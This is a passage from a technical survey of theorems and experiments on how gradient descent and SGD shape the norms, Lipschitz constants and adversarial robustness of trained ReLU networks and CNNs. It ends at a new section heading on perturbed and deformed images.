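Photographs seem closer to the favourable case. A 3×3 colour patch from CIFAR-10 contains 27 numbers, but three directions account for 90% of the variance across patches. Whole images need more than 100 directions to reach the same share. Liang and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent to train a CNN and a fully connected network of the same width on CIFAR-10 images with noisy labels. Both ended up hovering around the curvature limit. The fully connected network fitted the noise, while the CNN's training loss levelled off near the noise level.

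These experiments tested accuracy on new images, not resistance to perturbations, but the theorem also has a consequence for the Lipschitz constant. A 32×32 image has 900 patches of 3×3 pixels, and each pixel belongs to at most nine of them, so averaging over the patches makes the Lipschitz constant at most a tenth of the path norm. With $\eta=0.2$ and a perfect fit, the weighted sum is at most 4.5. If every $g_k$ were at least 0.01, the path norm would be at most 450 and the Lipschitz constant at most 45. The theorem does not guarantee such a minimum for $g_k$, and the construction with one filter per image rules out a minimum that holds for every data set. Liang and colleagues leave deep CNNs to future work, because their later layers receive patches of features that change during training.

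## Proven cases in which training ends in large norms or unstable networks

Gradient descent favours small norms or smooth functions under the conditions of the theorems above. Other theorems show that, on some data, it ends with a very large norm, or with a network far less stable than another that fits the same data.

### A norm that grows as the error shrinks

The clearest example of a diverging norm comes from matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, consider the matrix

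$$W=\begin{pmatrix}?&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

They write $W$ as a product of two or more square matrices and train these by gradient flow on the squared errors at the three known entries. The model is a fully connected linear network with two inputs and two outputs, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of $W$. The training data do not determine the missing entry $w_{11}$, which is the effect of the first input on the first output. Setting $w_{11}$ to zero gives $W$ a spectral norm of 1, the smallest possible.

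Gradient flow often cannot reach that solution, because it never changes the sign of the determinant, $w_{11}w_{22}-w_{12}w_{21}$. The determinant's absolute value is the product of the two singular values of $W$, the factors by which $W$ stretches along its two main directions. A singular value changes more slowly the closer it gets to zero, so it never reaches zero, and the determinant cannot change sign. The solution with $w_{11}=0$ has determinant $-1$, so gradient flow cannot reach it if the determinant starts positive.

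Late in training, the two off-diagonal entries are close to 1, so a positive determinant requires $w_{11}w_{22}$ to exceed about 1. When $w_{22}$, which is being fitted to zero, reaches 0.01, the free entry $w_{11}$ must be at least about 100. When $w_{22}$ reaches 0.001, $w_{11}$ must be at least about 1,000. If $w_{11}$ is 100, a change of 0.01 in the first input changes the first output by 1. Razin and Cohen proved that every norm of $W$ is at least $a/\sqrt{\mathcal L}-b$, where $\mathcal L$ is the loss and the constants $a>0$ and $b$ depend on the norm. All norms therefore go to infinity as the loss goes to zero. The product of the layers' spectral norms does too, since it is never smaller than the spectral norm of $W$.

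With the usual random starting weights, the determinant is positive half the time. Starting closer to zero doesn't change this, because scaling down the weights doesn't change the determinant's sign. The theorem assumes that neighbouring layers start out balanced, meaning that $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}=W_lW_l^\top$. It also assumes that the loss reaches zero, which Razin and Cohen proved only for two layers whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix. In other cases they relied on experiments, which showed the same growth.

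The norm goes to infinity only because the known diagonal entry is exactly zero. If it were 0.1, the free entry would only have to reach about 10. The solution would still be far from the minimum-norm one, so the example still holds under small changes to the data. It has no exact counterpart in image classification, where the labels normally specify every output, but it rules out a guarantee that covers all data and all starting weights.

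Razin and Cohen suggest that gradient descent tends towards low rank here. As $w_{11}$ grows, one singular value dominates and $W$ gets closer to a matrix of rank 1. They found a similar tendency in experiments on tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices. Factorising a tensor corresponds to training a convolutional arithmetic circuit, a relative of the CNN that multiplies features together and has no ReLUs. Their theorem about diverging norms does not extend to those circuits.

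Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that for a single ReLU neuron trained with squared error, no explicit function of the weights exactly characterises which solution gradient descent reaches, although one does so approximately. For networks with one hidden layer, the only general property of this kind is the balance between neighbouring layers that Ma and Ying relied on. The result doesn't show that any norm becomes large, but it means a guarantee for squared error would need assumptions about the data, like the nearly perpendicular inputs of Lai and colleagues.

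### One perturbation for every training image

With the logistic loss, gradient flow converges to a stationary point of Lyu and Li's margin problem, so it tends towards weights that are small relative to the margin. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that this tendency can make a network's predictions sensitive to small changes in the input.

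An example adapted from theirs shows why. The training set has 2,500 images with $d=10{,}000$ pixels each. Image $i$ has the value 100 at pixel $i$ and zero everywhere else, so all the images have length 100 and are perpendicular to each other. Half have label $+1$ and half have label $-1$. The table compares three two-layer ReLU networks that give every image a margin of exactly 1.

| Network | Smallest sum of squared weights | Product of spectral norms | Shortest change that brings a training image to the threshold |
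|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per image, with a bias of $-1$ | 5,000 | 1 | 50 |
| One neuron per image, no bias | 50 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| One neuron per class, no bias | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2 |

With a bias of $-1$, each neuron responds only to its own image. An attacker has to change an image by at least 50 to switch on another neuron. But the bias increases the sum of squares, both directly and by requiring the neuron's other weights to be larger.

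Without the bias, every image gives all the other neurons an input of exactly zero, the point above which a ReLU switches on. Slightly increasing the 1,250 pixels that belong to the opposite class therefore switches on 1,250 opposing neurons at once, and their small contributions add up to overturn the prediction.

Sharing one neuron among all the images of a class requires an even smaller norm. The neuron's weight vector is a sum of 1,250 perpendicular vectors, so its length grows with the square root of the number of vectors, whereas the norm required by separate neurons grows in proportion to that number. The shared neuron responds to every image in its class, and an attacker can perturb any one of those images along all 1,250 directions.

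The most stable network in the table has the largest product of spectral norms and the largest sum of squares. This is consistent with the stability theorem for ReLU networks, which guarantees a distance of 1 for the network with biases and 2 for the network with shared neurons. The network with biases exceeds its guarantee by a factor of 50, because its slope is steep only where many neurons are active together. The slope reaches the Lipschitz constant of 1 only at images at least 25 times as long as the training images. Gradient descent can therefore favour a small norm, even one that appears in a stability bound, and still fail to find a network that is much more stable around the data.

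Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers any two-layer ReLU network, however wide, that gradient flow trains to zero loss. It assumes that the $m$ training images are vectors of length $\sqrt d$ and that $m$ is at most about $d/(3(p+1))$, where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two of them. When the classes are of similar size, there is a single vector of length on the order of $\sqrt{d/m}$ that flips the prediction for every positive training image when subtracted and for every negative one when added. Yet there is a network with one neuron per image whose predictions flip only under a change of length on the order of $\sqrt d$.

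The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which make each neuron's weight vector a weighted sum of training images,

$$w_j=v_j\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,y_i\,s_{ij}\,x_i .$$

Here $v_j$ is the neuron's outgoing weight, no $\lambda_i$ is negative, and $s_{ij}$ is the slope of the neuron's ReLU at image $i$. A neuron with $v_j > 0$, which pushes the output toward the positive class, therefore has positive coefficients on positive images and negative coefficients on negative ones. Moving any image in the direction $-\sum_i y_ix_i$ lowers the input to every neuron with $v_j > 0$ and raises the input to every neuron with $v_j < 0$. Since the images are nearly perpendicular, the inner products between different images are too small to reverse this.

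Some opposing neurons may be off at first. Vardi and colleagues show that a short initial move brings all of them to the point of switching on, and that a second move then raises their combined output enough to flip the label. The neurons must respond strongly enough for this, because otherwise the network could not give the negative images a margin of 1.

The theorem limits the number of images, to roughly $\sqrt d$ up to a logarithmic factor if they are random. Experiments suggest that this limit is an artifact of the proof. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with random labels, in up to 1,000 dimensions and with as many as $d^{1.5}$ examples (about 32,000). At least 92% of the examples ended up with margins close to the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped the predictions for all of these. In separate runs with $d$ examples, changing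 the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely affected the perturbation's length.

### Clusters and new images

A perturbation that works on training images might fail on new ones. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to test data by replacing single images with clusters. The data have $k$ clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$. Each image is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise, and all images in a cluster share a label. The training set can be very large, but it needs at least about $k\ln^2d$ images so that every cluster appears in it.

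If gradient flow gets the average loss below $1/n$ on $n$ training images drawn from $k$ clusters, it provably converges to a network that classifies almost all new images correctly. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, an attacker can change the network's answer on almost all of those images by adding or subtracting a single vector with a length on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$. A network with one neuron per cluster, each with a negative bias, is just as accurate and withstands any perturbation shorter than $\sqrt d/8$, a distance larger by a factor on the order of $\sqrt k$.

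The vector depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so it works on every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach on these data. Similarly, with real adversarial examples, one perturbation often fools a network on many images, and perturbations found for one network often fool others.

When the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image also gets nearly every new image right, and changing its prediction takes a change to the image on the order of $\sqrt d$, so the network's fragility doesn't come from the data. It doesn't come from overfitting either, because the bias that makes the network fragile also makes it accurate on new images.

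Frei and colleagues' theorem includes an explicit condition on how well separated the clusters must be. For ten clusters with perpendicular centres, this condition requires about 3,400 dimensions if the clusters have a radius of about 1, and about 50 million if the radius is close to $\sqrt d$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the theorem comes close to applying at realistic dimensions only when the clusters are very tight, and photographs do not form such tight clusters in pixel space.

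### Averaging during training

Theorems about stationary points describe the end of training, which a network approaches very slowly. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, followed gradient descent step by step on similar data, with exactly perpendicular cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$. They started from very small weights, trained only the first layer and kept the output weights fixed. After a limited number of steps, every neuron that votes for the positive class has a weight vector close to

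$$\lambda\sum_{j\in J_+}\frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2},$$

where $J_+$ is the set of positive clusters and $\lambda$ is the same for all these neurons. The other neurons do the same with the negative clusters. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging. It leaves the network open to perturbations on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$, although a network that withstands perturbations on the order of $\sqrt d$ exists.

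The early steps of training help explain the averaging. When the weights are tiny, all scores are near zero, so the logistic loss gives every training image almost equal influence on the gradient. If a neuron raises the score for the positive class, gradient descent moves its weights towards all the positive clusters for which it is active and away from all such negative clusters. The two-class labels do not favour specialising in one cluster.

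Li and colleagues tested this by training a similar network to predict each image's cluster instead of its class. They then summed the probabilities of the positive clusters and of the negative clusters separately to recover the original two-class decision. Under the same assumptions, they proved that each neuron now aligns with a single cluster centre and that the classifier withstands perturbations on the order of $\sqrt d$.

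Finer labels do not guarantee a stable network. Li and colleagues constructed another network that classifies the clusters correctly, has almost zero loss and is still fragile at $\sqrt{d/k}$. The stable network therefore results from the bias of gradient descent, as does the fragile one when there are only two labels. Whether implicit regularisation helps stability can depend on which classes the network is trained to distinguish.

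The theorem needs extreme proportions, with $d$ at least on the order of $k^{10}$ and the number of images at least on the order of $k^7$. An experiment with ResNet-18, a standard deep CNN, gives some evidence outside those conditions. Li and colleagues trained it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using either the usual ten labels or the same labels merged into two classes. The networks trained with ten labels made the two-class decision more accurately on attacked images than those trained with two.

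### A different activation

Can a change to the network have the same effect as a change to the labels? Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two-class labels and replaced the ReLU. In their data, the $K$ cluster centres have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Their polynomial ReLU (pReLU) computes

$$\frac{\max(0,\langle x,w\rangle)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

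For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU response multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. Setting $p=1$ gives the ReLU, and a larger $p$ makes the neuron respond much less to inputs that only partly match its weights.

Suppose a class has 50 clusters. A neuron pointing in their average direction has a cosine of 0.14 with each centre. To give every cluster a score of 1, the product of its incoming and outgoing weights must be about 7 with an ordinary ReLU ($p=1$) and about 350 with $p=3$. Fifty separate neurons, each pointing at one centre, need a total of 50 for either activation. The averaging solution therefore has the smaller norm when $p=1$, the two are equal when $p=2$, and the specialised solution has the smaller norm when $p=3$, so the same preference for small weights leads to different networks depending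 on $p$.

Min and Vidal proved that, for data in $K$ clusters, a network of averaging ReLU neurons fails at perturbations slightly longer than $1/\sqrt K$, while a network with one pReLU neuron per cluster withstands perturbations up to almost $\sqrt2/2$ if $p\ge2$ and the clusters are tight enough. For 100 clusters, these distances are 0.1 and 0.71. They constructed these networks explicitly rather than training them. They conjectured that gradient flow finds them for $p=1$, the ReLU case, and for a range of $p$ starting at 3, and supported this with experiments and a partial analysis. Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU case for networks with fixed output weights. The exponent $p$ can't be too large, because a neuron would then respond to almost nothing and receive almost no gradient.

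All these theorems about trained networks concern two-layer, fully connected networks, in which a neuron's weight vector can point in the direction of a whole image or an average of whole images. A small convolutional filter processes one patch at a time and applies the same weights at every position. Its weights might similarly align with an average of patches, but neither these proofs nor the example with 2,500 images would carry over directly. Vardi and colleagues list other architectures, including deeper ReLU networks, as an open question.

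### A limit for every training method

Another theorem does cover CNNs, because it makes almost no use of the architecture. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any network that fits noisy labels. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ images with $d$ pixel values each must satisfy

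$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, set out its three assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, so that even the best possible predictor would make errors.
- A small change to the parameters changes the output by a limited amount, and the parameters themselves are no larger than some polynomial in $n$ and $d$.
- The images come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ rarely differs from its average by much more than $L/\sqrt d$. The uniform distribution on a sphere of radius 1 is an example.

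The proof is easiest to see when the labels are coin flips, 0 or 1. Under isoperimetry, a fixed function $f$ cannot take both values often, so it takes one of them with probability below about $e^{-d/\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2}$. To fit the labels, $f$ would have to take that unlikely value on roughly $n/2$ independent images. The chance that $f$ fits all the labels is therefore about $e^{-nd/\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2}$, up to constants in the exponent.

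Every network with $p$ bounded parameters is close to one of about $e^p$ functions on a finite grid. The chance that any function on the grid fits the labels is then at most about $e^{\,p-nd/\mathrm{Lip}^2}$, which is negligible unless $\mathrm{Lip}^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

CIFAR-10 has $n=50{,}000$ training images and $d=3{,}072$. A network the size of ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, which gives

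$$\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000\times3{,}072}{11{,}000{,}000}}\approx3.7.$$

The formula assumes images scaled to a length of about 1. Lowering the bound to 1 would take about 154 million parameters, but fitting 50,000 labels takes only about 50,000 parameters. The RKHS norm and the product of spectral norms are never smaller than the Lipschitz constant, so the same lower bound applies to them wherever they are defined.

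The figure of 3.7 shows how the bound scales and is not a prediction for CIFAR-10. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with explicit constants and requires $n\varepsilon^2\ge2^{12}\log(16/\delta)$, where $\varepsilon$ is at most the variance of the label noise and the result holds with probability $1-\delta$. For $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the variance must be at least 0.69. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, reaching that variance requires flipping at least 22% of them at random, and CIFAR-10 has far less label noise than that.

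The dimension is also uncertain. Photographs vary mostly along a small share of the possible directions, and with an effective dimension of 100 the formula would give only 0.67. The same 2026 paper extends the law to other settings, including networks with several outputs and training sets whose examples depend on each other. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) covers two-layer networks whose weights can be any size.

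If the law's assumptions hold, no training method, including SGD, can guarantee a small norm for a network with too few parameters. The law doesn't imply that a network with enough parameters will be stable. Frei and colleagues' theorem holds at every width, so in their setting gradient flow ends at a fragile network no matter how many parameters it has.

### The cost of fitting exactly

Bubeck and Sellke's bound depends on label noise, but fitting the data exactly can reduce robustness even without noise. Donhauser and colleagues (2021) proved this for linear regression and linear classification in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. In their setting, a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared weights) improves accuracy on perturbed inputs by preventing an exact fit.

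This can happen in a small regression problem where the training inputs are the four points $(\pm1,\pm0.1)$ and the target is the sum of the two coordinates, with no noise. Only the weights $(1,1)$ fit exactly, so gradient descent on the squared error alone must end there. If an attacker can move the input by up to 0.5 without changing the target, the error can reach 0.5 times the length of the weight vector, or about 0.71.

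Adding a penalty of 0.1 times the squared length of the weights to the mean squared error changes the solution to about $(0.91,0.09)$. This solution has an error of 0.18 on two of the four unperturbed inputs, but its largest error under attack is 0.46 on two inputs and 0.64 on the other two, all below 0.71. The second coordinate varies so little that ignoring most of it barely reduces accuracy, yet an exact fit needs a large weight on it. Implicit regularisation cannot help in this example, because there is only one exact solution.

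Overparameterised models have many exact solutions, and a result about one need not apply to the rest. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) raises this objection to earlier theory, which did not rule out more robust interpolating methods.

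## Norms measured during ordinary training

Few practical networks meet the conditions of these theorems, so several groups have measured the norms of trained networks. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is infeasible, so they bound it from below by the largest input gradient among the training images and from above by the product of the layers' spectral norms.

### Growth over a training run

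Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked both bounds during training, mostly without explicit regularisation. Their simplest experiment used MNIST1D, a small dataset modelled on MNIST, with 4,000 training examples of 40 numbers each. The network was fully connected, with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no biases. They trained it with SGD on the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to more than two classes.

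At a width of 256 neurons, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound grew 66-fold. At a width of 65,536, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. In one run at the smaller width, the lower bound rose from 0.37 before training to 8.0 after 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) and 19.4 after 50,000.

Some growth is unavoidable, because an untrained network gives nearly the same scores to every input. It is very stable but useless, and it has to become more sensitive to tell the classes apart. However, the growth continued long after the early epochs. Khromov and Singh modeled the bound in the later part of each run as a power of the training time. With an exponent of 0.5, the bound doubles when training lasts four times as long.

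| Network and data | Loss | Exponent for the lower bound | Exponent for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST1D | Cross-entropy | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Fully connected, MNIST1D | Squared error | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 0.49 | 7.32 |

The last row is for a deep CNN trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs. Its exponents mean that the lower bound rose by about 22% and the upper bound rose 19-fold between epochs 60 and 90. This network is an exception to the rule of no explicit regularisation. Khromov and Singh trained it with weight decay of 0.0001, so the bounds grew despite a mild pressure towards smaller weights.

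Even with 65,536 neurons, the widest network on MNIST1D did not stay in the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move, for the whole run. The product of its two layers' norms grew tenfold, so at least one of those norms more than tripled.

Khromov and Singh also derived a limit on how fast the Lipschitz constant can grow. If no loss gradient is longer than $B$, then $T$ steps of size $\eta$ move the weights by at most $B\eta T$. If any image's scores also change by at most $C$ per unit of distance the weights move, then for two images at a distance $r$, the ratio of score difference to distance can increase by at most $2CB\eta T/r$. This limit grows in proportion to the number of steps, faster than the lower bound they measured. Because it is only an upper limit, it does not explain why the bounds grow at all.

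### Do larger scores explain the growth?

Under cross-entropy loss, training keeps raising the scores after the network has fitted every label. Larger scores raise the margins along with both bounds, so a 63-fold increase could mean little for stability.

The runs with squared error test this objection, because squared error penalizes scores that grow past their fixed targets. Both bounds still grew, with larger exponents than under cross-entropy. The exponents come from different stretches of training, after epoch 75,000 for squared error and after epoch 2,500 for cross-entropy, so the difference may mean little. The runs do show that the growth doesn't depend on a loss that rewards ever-larger scores, though part of it may come from scores that had not yet reached their targets.

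Squared error sets fixed targets for the scores. If a fitted example scores 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, its margin stays at 1, and any later increase in the product of spectral norms shortens the distance over which the product guarantees a stable prediction. Cross-entropy doesn't fix the margin, so we would have to divide the bounds by it. In the run described above, the lower bound rose from 9.9 at epoch 10,000 to 19.4 at epoch 50,000. If the smallest margin also doubled, the network became no easier to fool by this measure, but if the margin rose by only half, the ratio of margin to gradient fell by about a quarter.

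Lyu and Li's theorem gives a reason to expect margins to grow with the norm. Once gradient flow has fitted the data, their smoothed normalised margin never falls, so the safe distance it guarantees doesn't shrink even while both raw bounds increase. The growth factors under cross-entropy show that SGD does not stop the norm from growing, but they don't show how the norm changes relative to the margin.

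### Forty orders of magnitude

For ResNet-50, Khromov and Singh found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the two bounds. The upper bound was around $10^{27}$ even before training, which takes only an average factor of 3.5 per layer over 50 layers. With an upper bound of $10^{40}$, even a margin of 100 would guarantee a stable prediction only for perturbations shorter than $10^{-38}$, so the stability theorem for ReLU networks gives no useful protection at this size.

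Several checks suggest that the lower bound is much closer than the upper bound to the network's real sensitivity near the data. In a two-dimensional problem with 45 training points, the lower bound was 136 and the upper bound 389. Khromov and Singh sampled the whole input region densely, and the largest gradient among a million points was 144. For CNNs on CIFAR-10, moving the training images by up to 0.5 with an adversarial attack changed the largest gradient by no more than 6%. However, the attack did not search specifically for steep points, so this check could have missed some.

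ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had a largest gradient of about 279 over all the ImageNet training images. Khromov and Singh then averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest gradients, and the gradients at these averages were less than twice as large. A gradient of 279 is far below the upper bound but not small in practice. Each image contains 150,528 numbers, rescaled to a typical size of about 1, so an image's typical length is about 390. At the image with the largest gradient, a perturbation of length 0.1, or 0.03% of that typical length, could shift the scores by about 28 if the gradient stayed the same.

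These checks provide little evidence about inputs unlike photographs. ResNets contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Soleymani, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the true Lipschitz constant of deep networks with such layers can grow exponentially with depth. So some of the enormous upper bound may reflect real sensitivity at unusual inputs, although the theorem doesn't establish how much in ResNet-50.

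### Larger networks can be smoother

Network size has a large effect on the final gradients. The table shows five-layer CNNs that Khromov and Singh trained on CIFAR-10, with one run at each size.

| Channels in the first layer | Number of weights | Largest input gradient on the training images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
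| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

The gradient is largest near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can first fit all the training images. Khromov and Singh place this threshold at about one weight per training image, or 50,000 weights here. The test error often also peaks near the threshold and falls again in larger networks, a pattern known as double descent.

A plausible explanation is that a network at the threshold can barely fit the data, and doing so requires steep slopes. Larger networks can fit the data in many ways, and SGD tends to find a smoother one. Networks trained with squared error show a similar peak, so differences in the scale of the scores are unlikely to be the whole cause.

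Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman independently reported the same pattern in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023). They trained CNNs and ResNet-18s of many widths on CIFAR images, with up to 20% of the labels replaced at random. They used SGD with momentum and a fixed step size, without weight decay or normalisation layers. They measured the root-mean-square gradient over the training images rather than the largest gradient, so a few extreme images had less influence on the result. Both this measure and the product of spectral norms peaked near the interpolation threshold.

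Gamba and colleagues also measured the average curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which peaked at the same place. This agrees with Ma and Ying's inequality, which links curvature to input gradients. The proof of that inequality doesn't carry over to convolutional layers, so the measurements on CNNs provide evidence that the theory could not.

Khromov and Singh saw the product of spectral norms rise again at very large widths in fully connected networks on MNIST1D. The norm in the ReLU stability theorem can therefore increase with width while the test error falls, so a smaller measured gradient does not guarantee a smaller product.

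The decline with size is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law, which sets a lower limit of about $\sqrt{nd/p}$ on the Lipschitz constant. Going from 20 to 40 channels roughly quadruples the number of weights $p$, which halves this limit. The measured gradient fell by a factor of 1.6. This compares trends but does not test the law, since CIFAR-10's labels contain little noise.

### Random labels and more data

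Harder tasks generally lead to larger norms. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky showed this in 2017 by training AlexNet, an early deep CNN, on the same images with either their true labels or random ones. The product of spectral norms was larger with random labels. The normalised margins, which are the margins divided by a measure built mainly from that product, were clearly smaller with random labels, so larger scores cannot account for the larger norms. They concluded that SGD selects networks whose complexity depends on the difficulty of the task.

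Khromov and Singh later found that this relationship has a limit. They trained CNNs of different widths on CIFAR-10 and randomly shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. The largest gradient rose with the share of shuffled labels until the network could no longer fit the noise, and then it fell. In the extreme case, a small network trained on labels of $+1$ or $-1$ chosen by coin flips can do no better than predict zero everywhere, and that function has a slope of zero. Wider networks could fit more noise before the gradient started to fall, and very wide ones fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones.

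Adding training data can also raise the norm. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks on different numbers of MNIST images and stopped each run once nearly all its training images had reached the same margin. The product of the layers' spectral norms increased with the number of images. Because the margin was the same in every run, the margin-normalised product increased too.

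This weakens the usual explanation of why such networks generalise. The earlier bound on the error for new images contains the term $\|f\|B/(\gamma\sqrt N)$, which shrinks with more data only if the norm grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$. Nagarajan and Kolter found that bounds of this general type, based on spectral and related norms, could get worse as the training set grew, even though the test error improved.

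Some growth in the norm is expected because a larger training set is more likely to contain two similar images with different labels, and the network needs a steep slope to separate them. For noisy labels, the limit in Bubeck and Sellke's law also rises with the number of images.

### A stochastic model of the layer norms

These measurements show the outcome of training but not which part of an SGD step raises a norm. *Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks* (Luo, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by modeling training with a stochastic differential equation, which describes a quantity that follows a steady trend while receiving random shocks. The trend comes from the average gradient, and the shocks come from the random choice of each batch.

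Let $\sigma$ be the spectral norm of a layer with weight matrix $W$. Let $v$ be the input direction that the layer stretches most and $u$ the direction of the resulting output, both of length 1. Over a short time $dt$, the model gives

$$d\sigma=-u^\top(\nabla_WL)\,v\,dt\;+\;\sqrt\eta\,\big\langle uv^\top,\Sigma^{1/2}dB\big\rangle\;+\;\frac\eta2\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)\,dt.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the gradient noise, $dB$ a random Gaussian shock and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $\sigma$ with respect to the weights. The three terms are the driving forces that Luo and colleagues identify:

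- The average gradient raises or lowers the norm, depending on how far it points along $uv^\top$, the direction in which $\sigma$ changes fastest.
- Batch noise along the same direction makes the norm fluctuate but has no effect on average.
- Batch noise also acts through the curvature of the norm, and this effect is a steady trend.

A two-by-two layer with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a spectral norm of 2. If the average gradient for the first entry is $-0.5$, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the norm to 2.05. Random changes of $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ to that entry would instead move the norm from 2 to 2.1 and 1.9, so their effects cancel on average. But changing an off-diagonal entry by 0.1 in either direction raises the norm to about 2.003. Because the spectral norm is a convex function of the weights, random off-diagonal changes that average to zero can never lower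 it on average.

The noise pushes layer norms up in proportion to the step size and in inverse proportion to the batch size, since averaging over more images reduces the noise. Small batches therefore raise layer norms directly, but they also tighten the curvature limit, which favours smaller input gradients. In Ma and Ying's experiments, input gradients tended to be smaller with small batches, so the second effect seems to have been stronger there.

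Near the end of training, the average gradient is small and the upward push on the norm may dominate. Luo's thesis, which contains the same model, includes a proposition on unbounded growth near convergence. That growth requires the noise to persist. At an exact fit under squared error, every image has a zero gradient, so the noise and the upward push disappear. Under cross-entropy, the gradients shrink but never reach zero.

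Luo and colleagues tested the model on a five-layer CNN, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 30,000 steps. They recorded the gradients of individual images in every layer and used them to calculate how the bound on the Lipschitz constant should change. By their account, the calculated and observed curves agree closely, including in the first 50 steps, when the bound does not always rise. The curves also agreed under several modifications to training, such as dropout and weight decay.

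This is good evidence that the three terms account for the changes in the norms. But the calculation uses gradients recorded during the same run, so we can't use it to predict the size of the norms before training. The model also treats noise in different layers as uncorrelated, and it tracks the product of the layer norms, which may be far above the true Lipschitz constant.

### Estimating the hidden penalty

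A falling or rising norm doesn't reveal whether training acts as if the objective contained a penalty on that norm. The gradient-matching method of Rudoler and colleagues tries to estimate such a penalty directly. If the final weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the data loss $L$ plus some hidden penalty $\mathcal R$, the two gradients must cancel:

$$-\nabla L(\hat\theta)=\nabla\mathcal R(\hat\theta).$$

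The left-hand side is easy to compute. The researcher proposes a form for $\mathcal R$, such as $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$, and chooses the coefficient that makes the two sides match as closely as possible.

Suppose training ends at the weights $(2,1)$ with a loss gradient of $(-0.2,-0.1)$. The proposed penalty has gradient $(4\lambda,2\lambda)$, so $\lambda=0.05$ cancels the loss gradient exactly. If the loss gradient were $(-0.2,-0.3)$, the best choice would be $\lambda=0.07$, which explains 75% of the gradient's squared length. Rudoler and colleagues use this percentage to judge whether the proposed penalty is suitable. A second version fits the penalty to the weight updates during training instead.

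They first tested the method on ReLU networks they had trained with known penalties on the absolute and squared weights. It recovered intermediate penalties quite accurately. Very weak penalties affected the gradients too little to be detected reliably, while very strong ones pushed so many weights close to zero that the two types of penalty became hard to tell apart.

Rudoler and colleagues next estimated penalties that were not in the objective. In linear regression, stopping gradient descent early has the same effect as a quadratic penalty that weakens as training continues, and the exact formula is known. With ten weights, this penalty has 55 unknown coefficients, but one trained model supplies only ten equations, so they combined models trained on different data sets and recovered the whole penalty. They also recovered the penalty that Barrett and Dherin had derived for finite step sizes,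 which applies to the squared norm of the loss gradient, with a coefficient close to the theoretical value.

The method was less successful with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training. For networks trained on MNIST, a penalty on the squared weights explained only a small part of the loss gradient. Networks retrained with the fitted penalty instead of dropout did not match the original networks' test performance. These results show that the method can reject a popular explanation as incomplete.

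None of the experiments in the main paper involves a CNN or a penalty on spectral norms, so they don't answer Bietti and Mairal's question. The method could in principle address it by proposing a penalty on each layer's spectral norm and fitting its coefficient to the updates of a CNN trained with SGD. The version based on the final weights wouldn't help with a network that fits its data exactly under squared error, because the loss gradient at those weights is zero, so the fitted coefficient would be zero whatever path SGD had taken to reach them.

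## Tests of trained networks on perturbed and deformed images

Another way to measure stability is to alter an image and record how much the network's scores change. Any change in the scores also gives a lower bound on the norm.

### From a changed score to a norm

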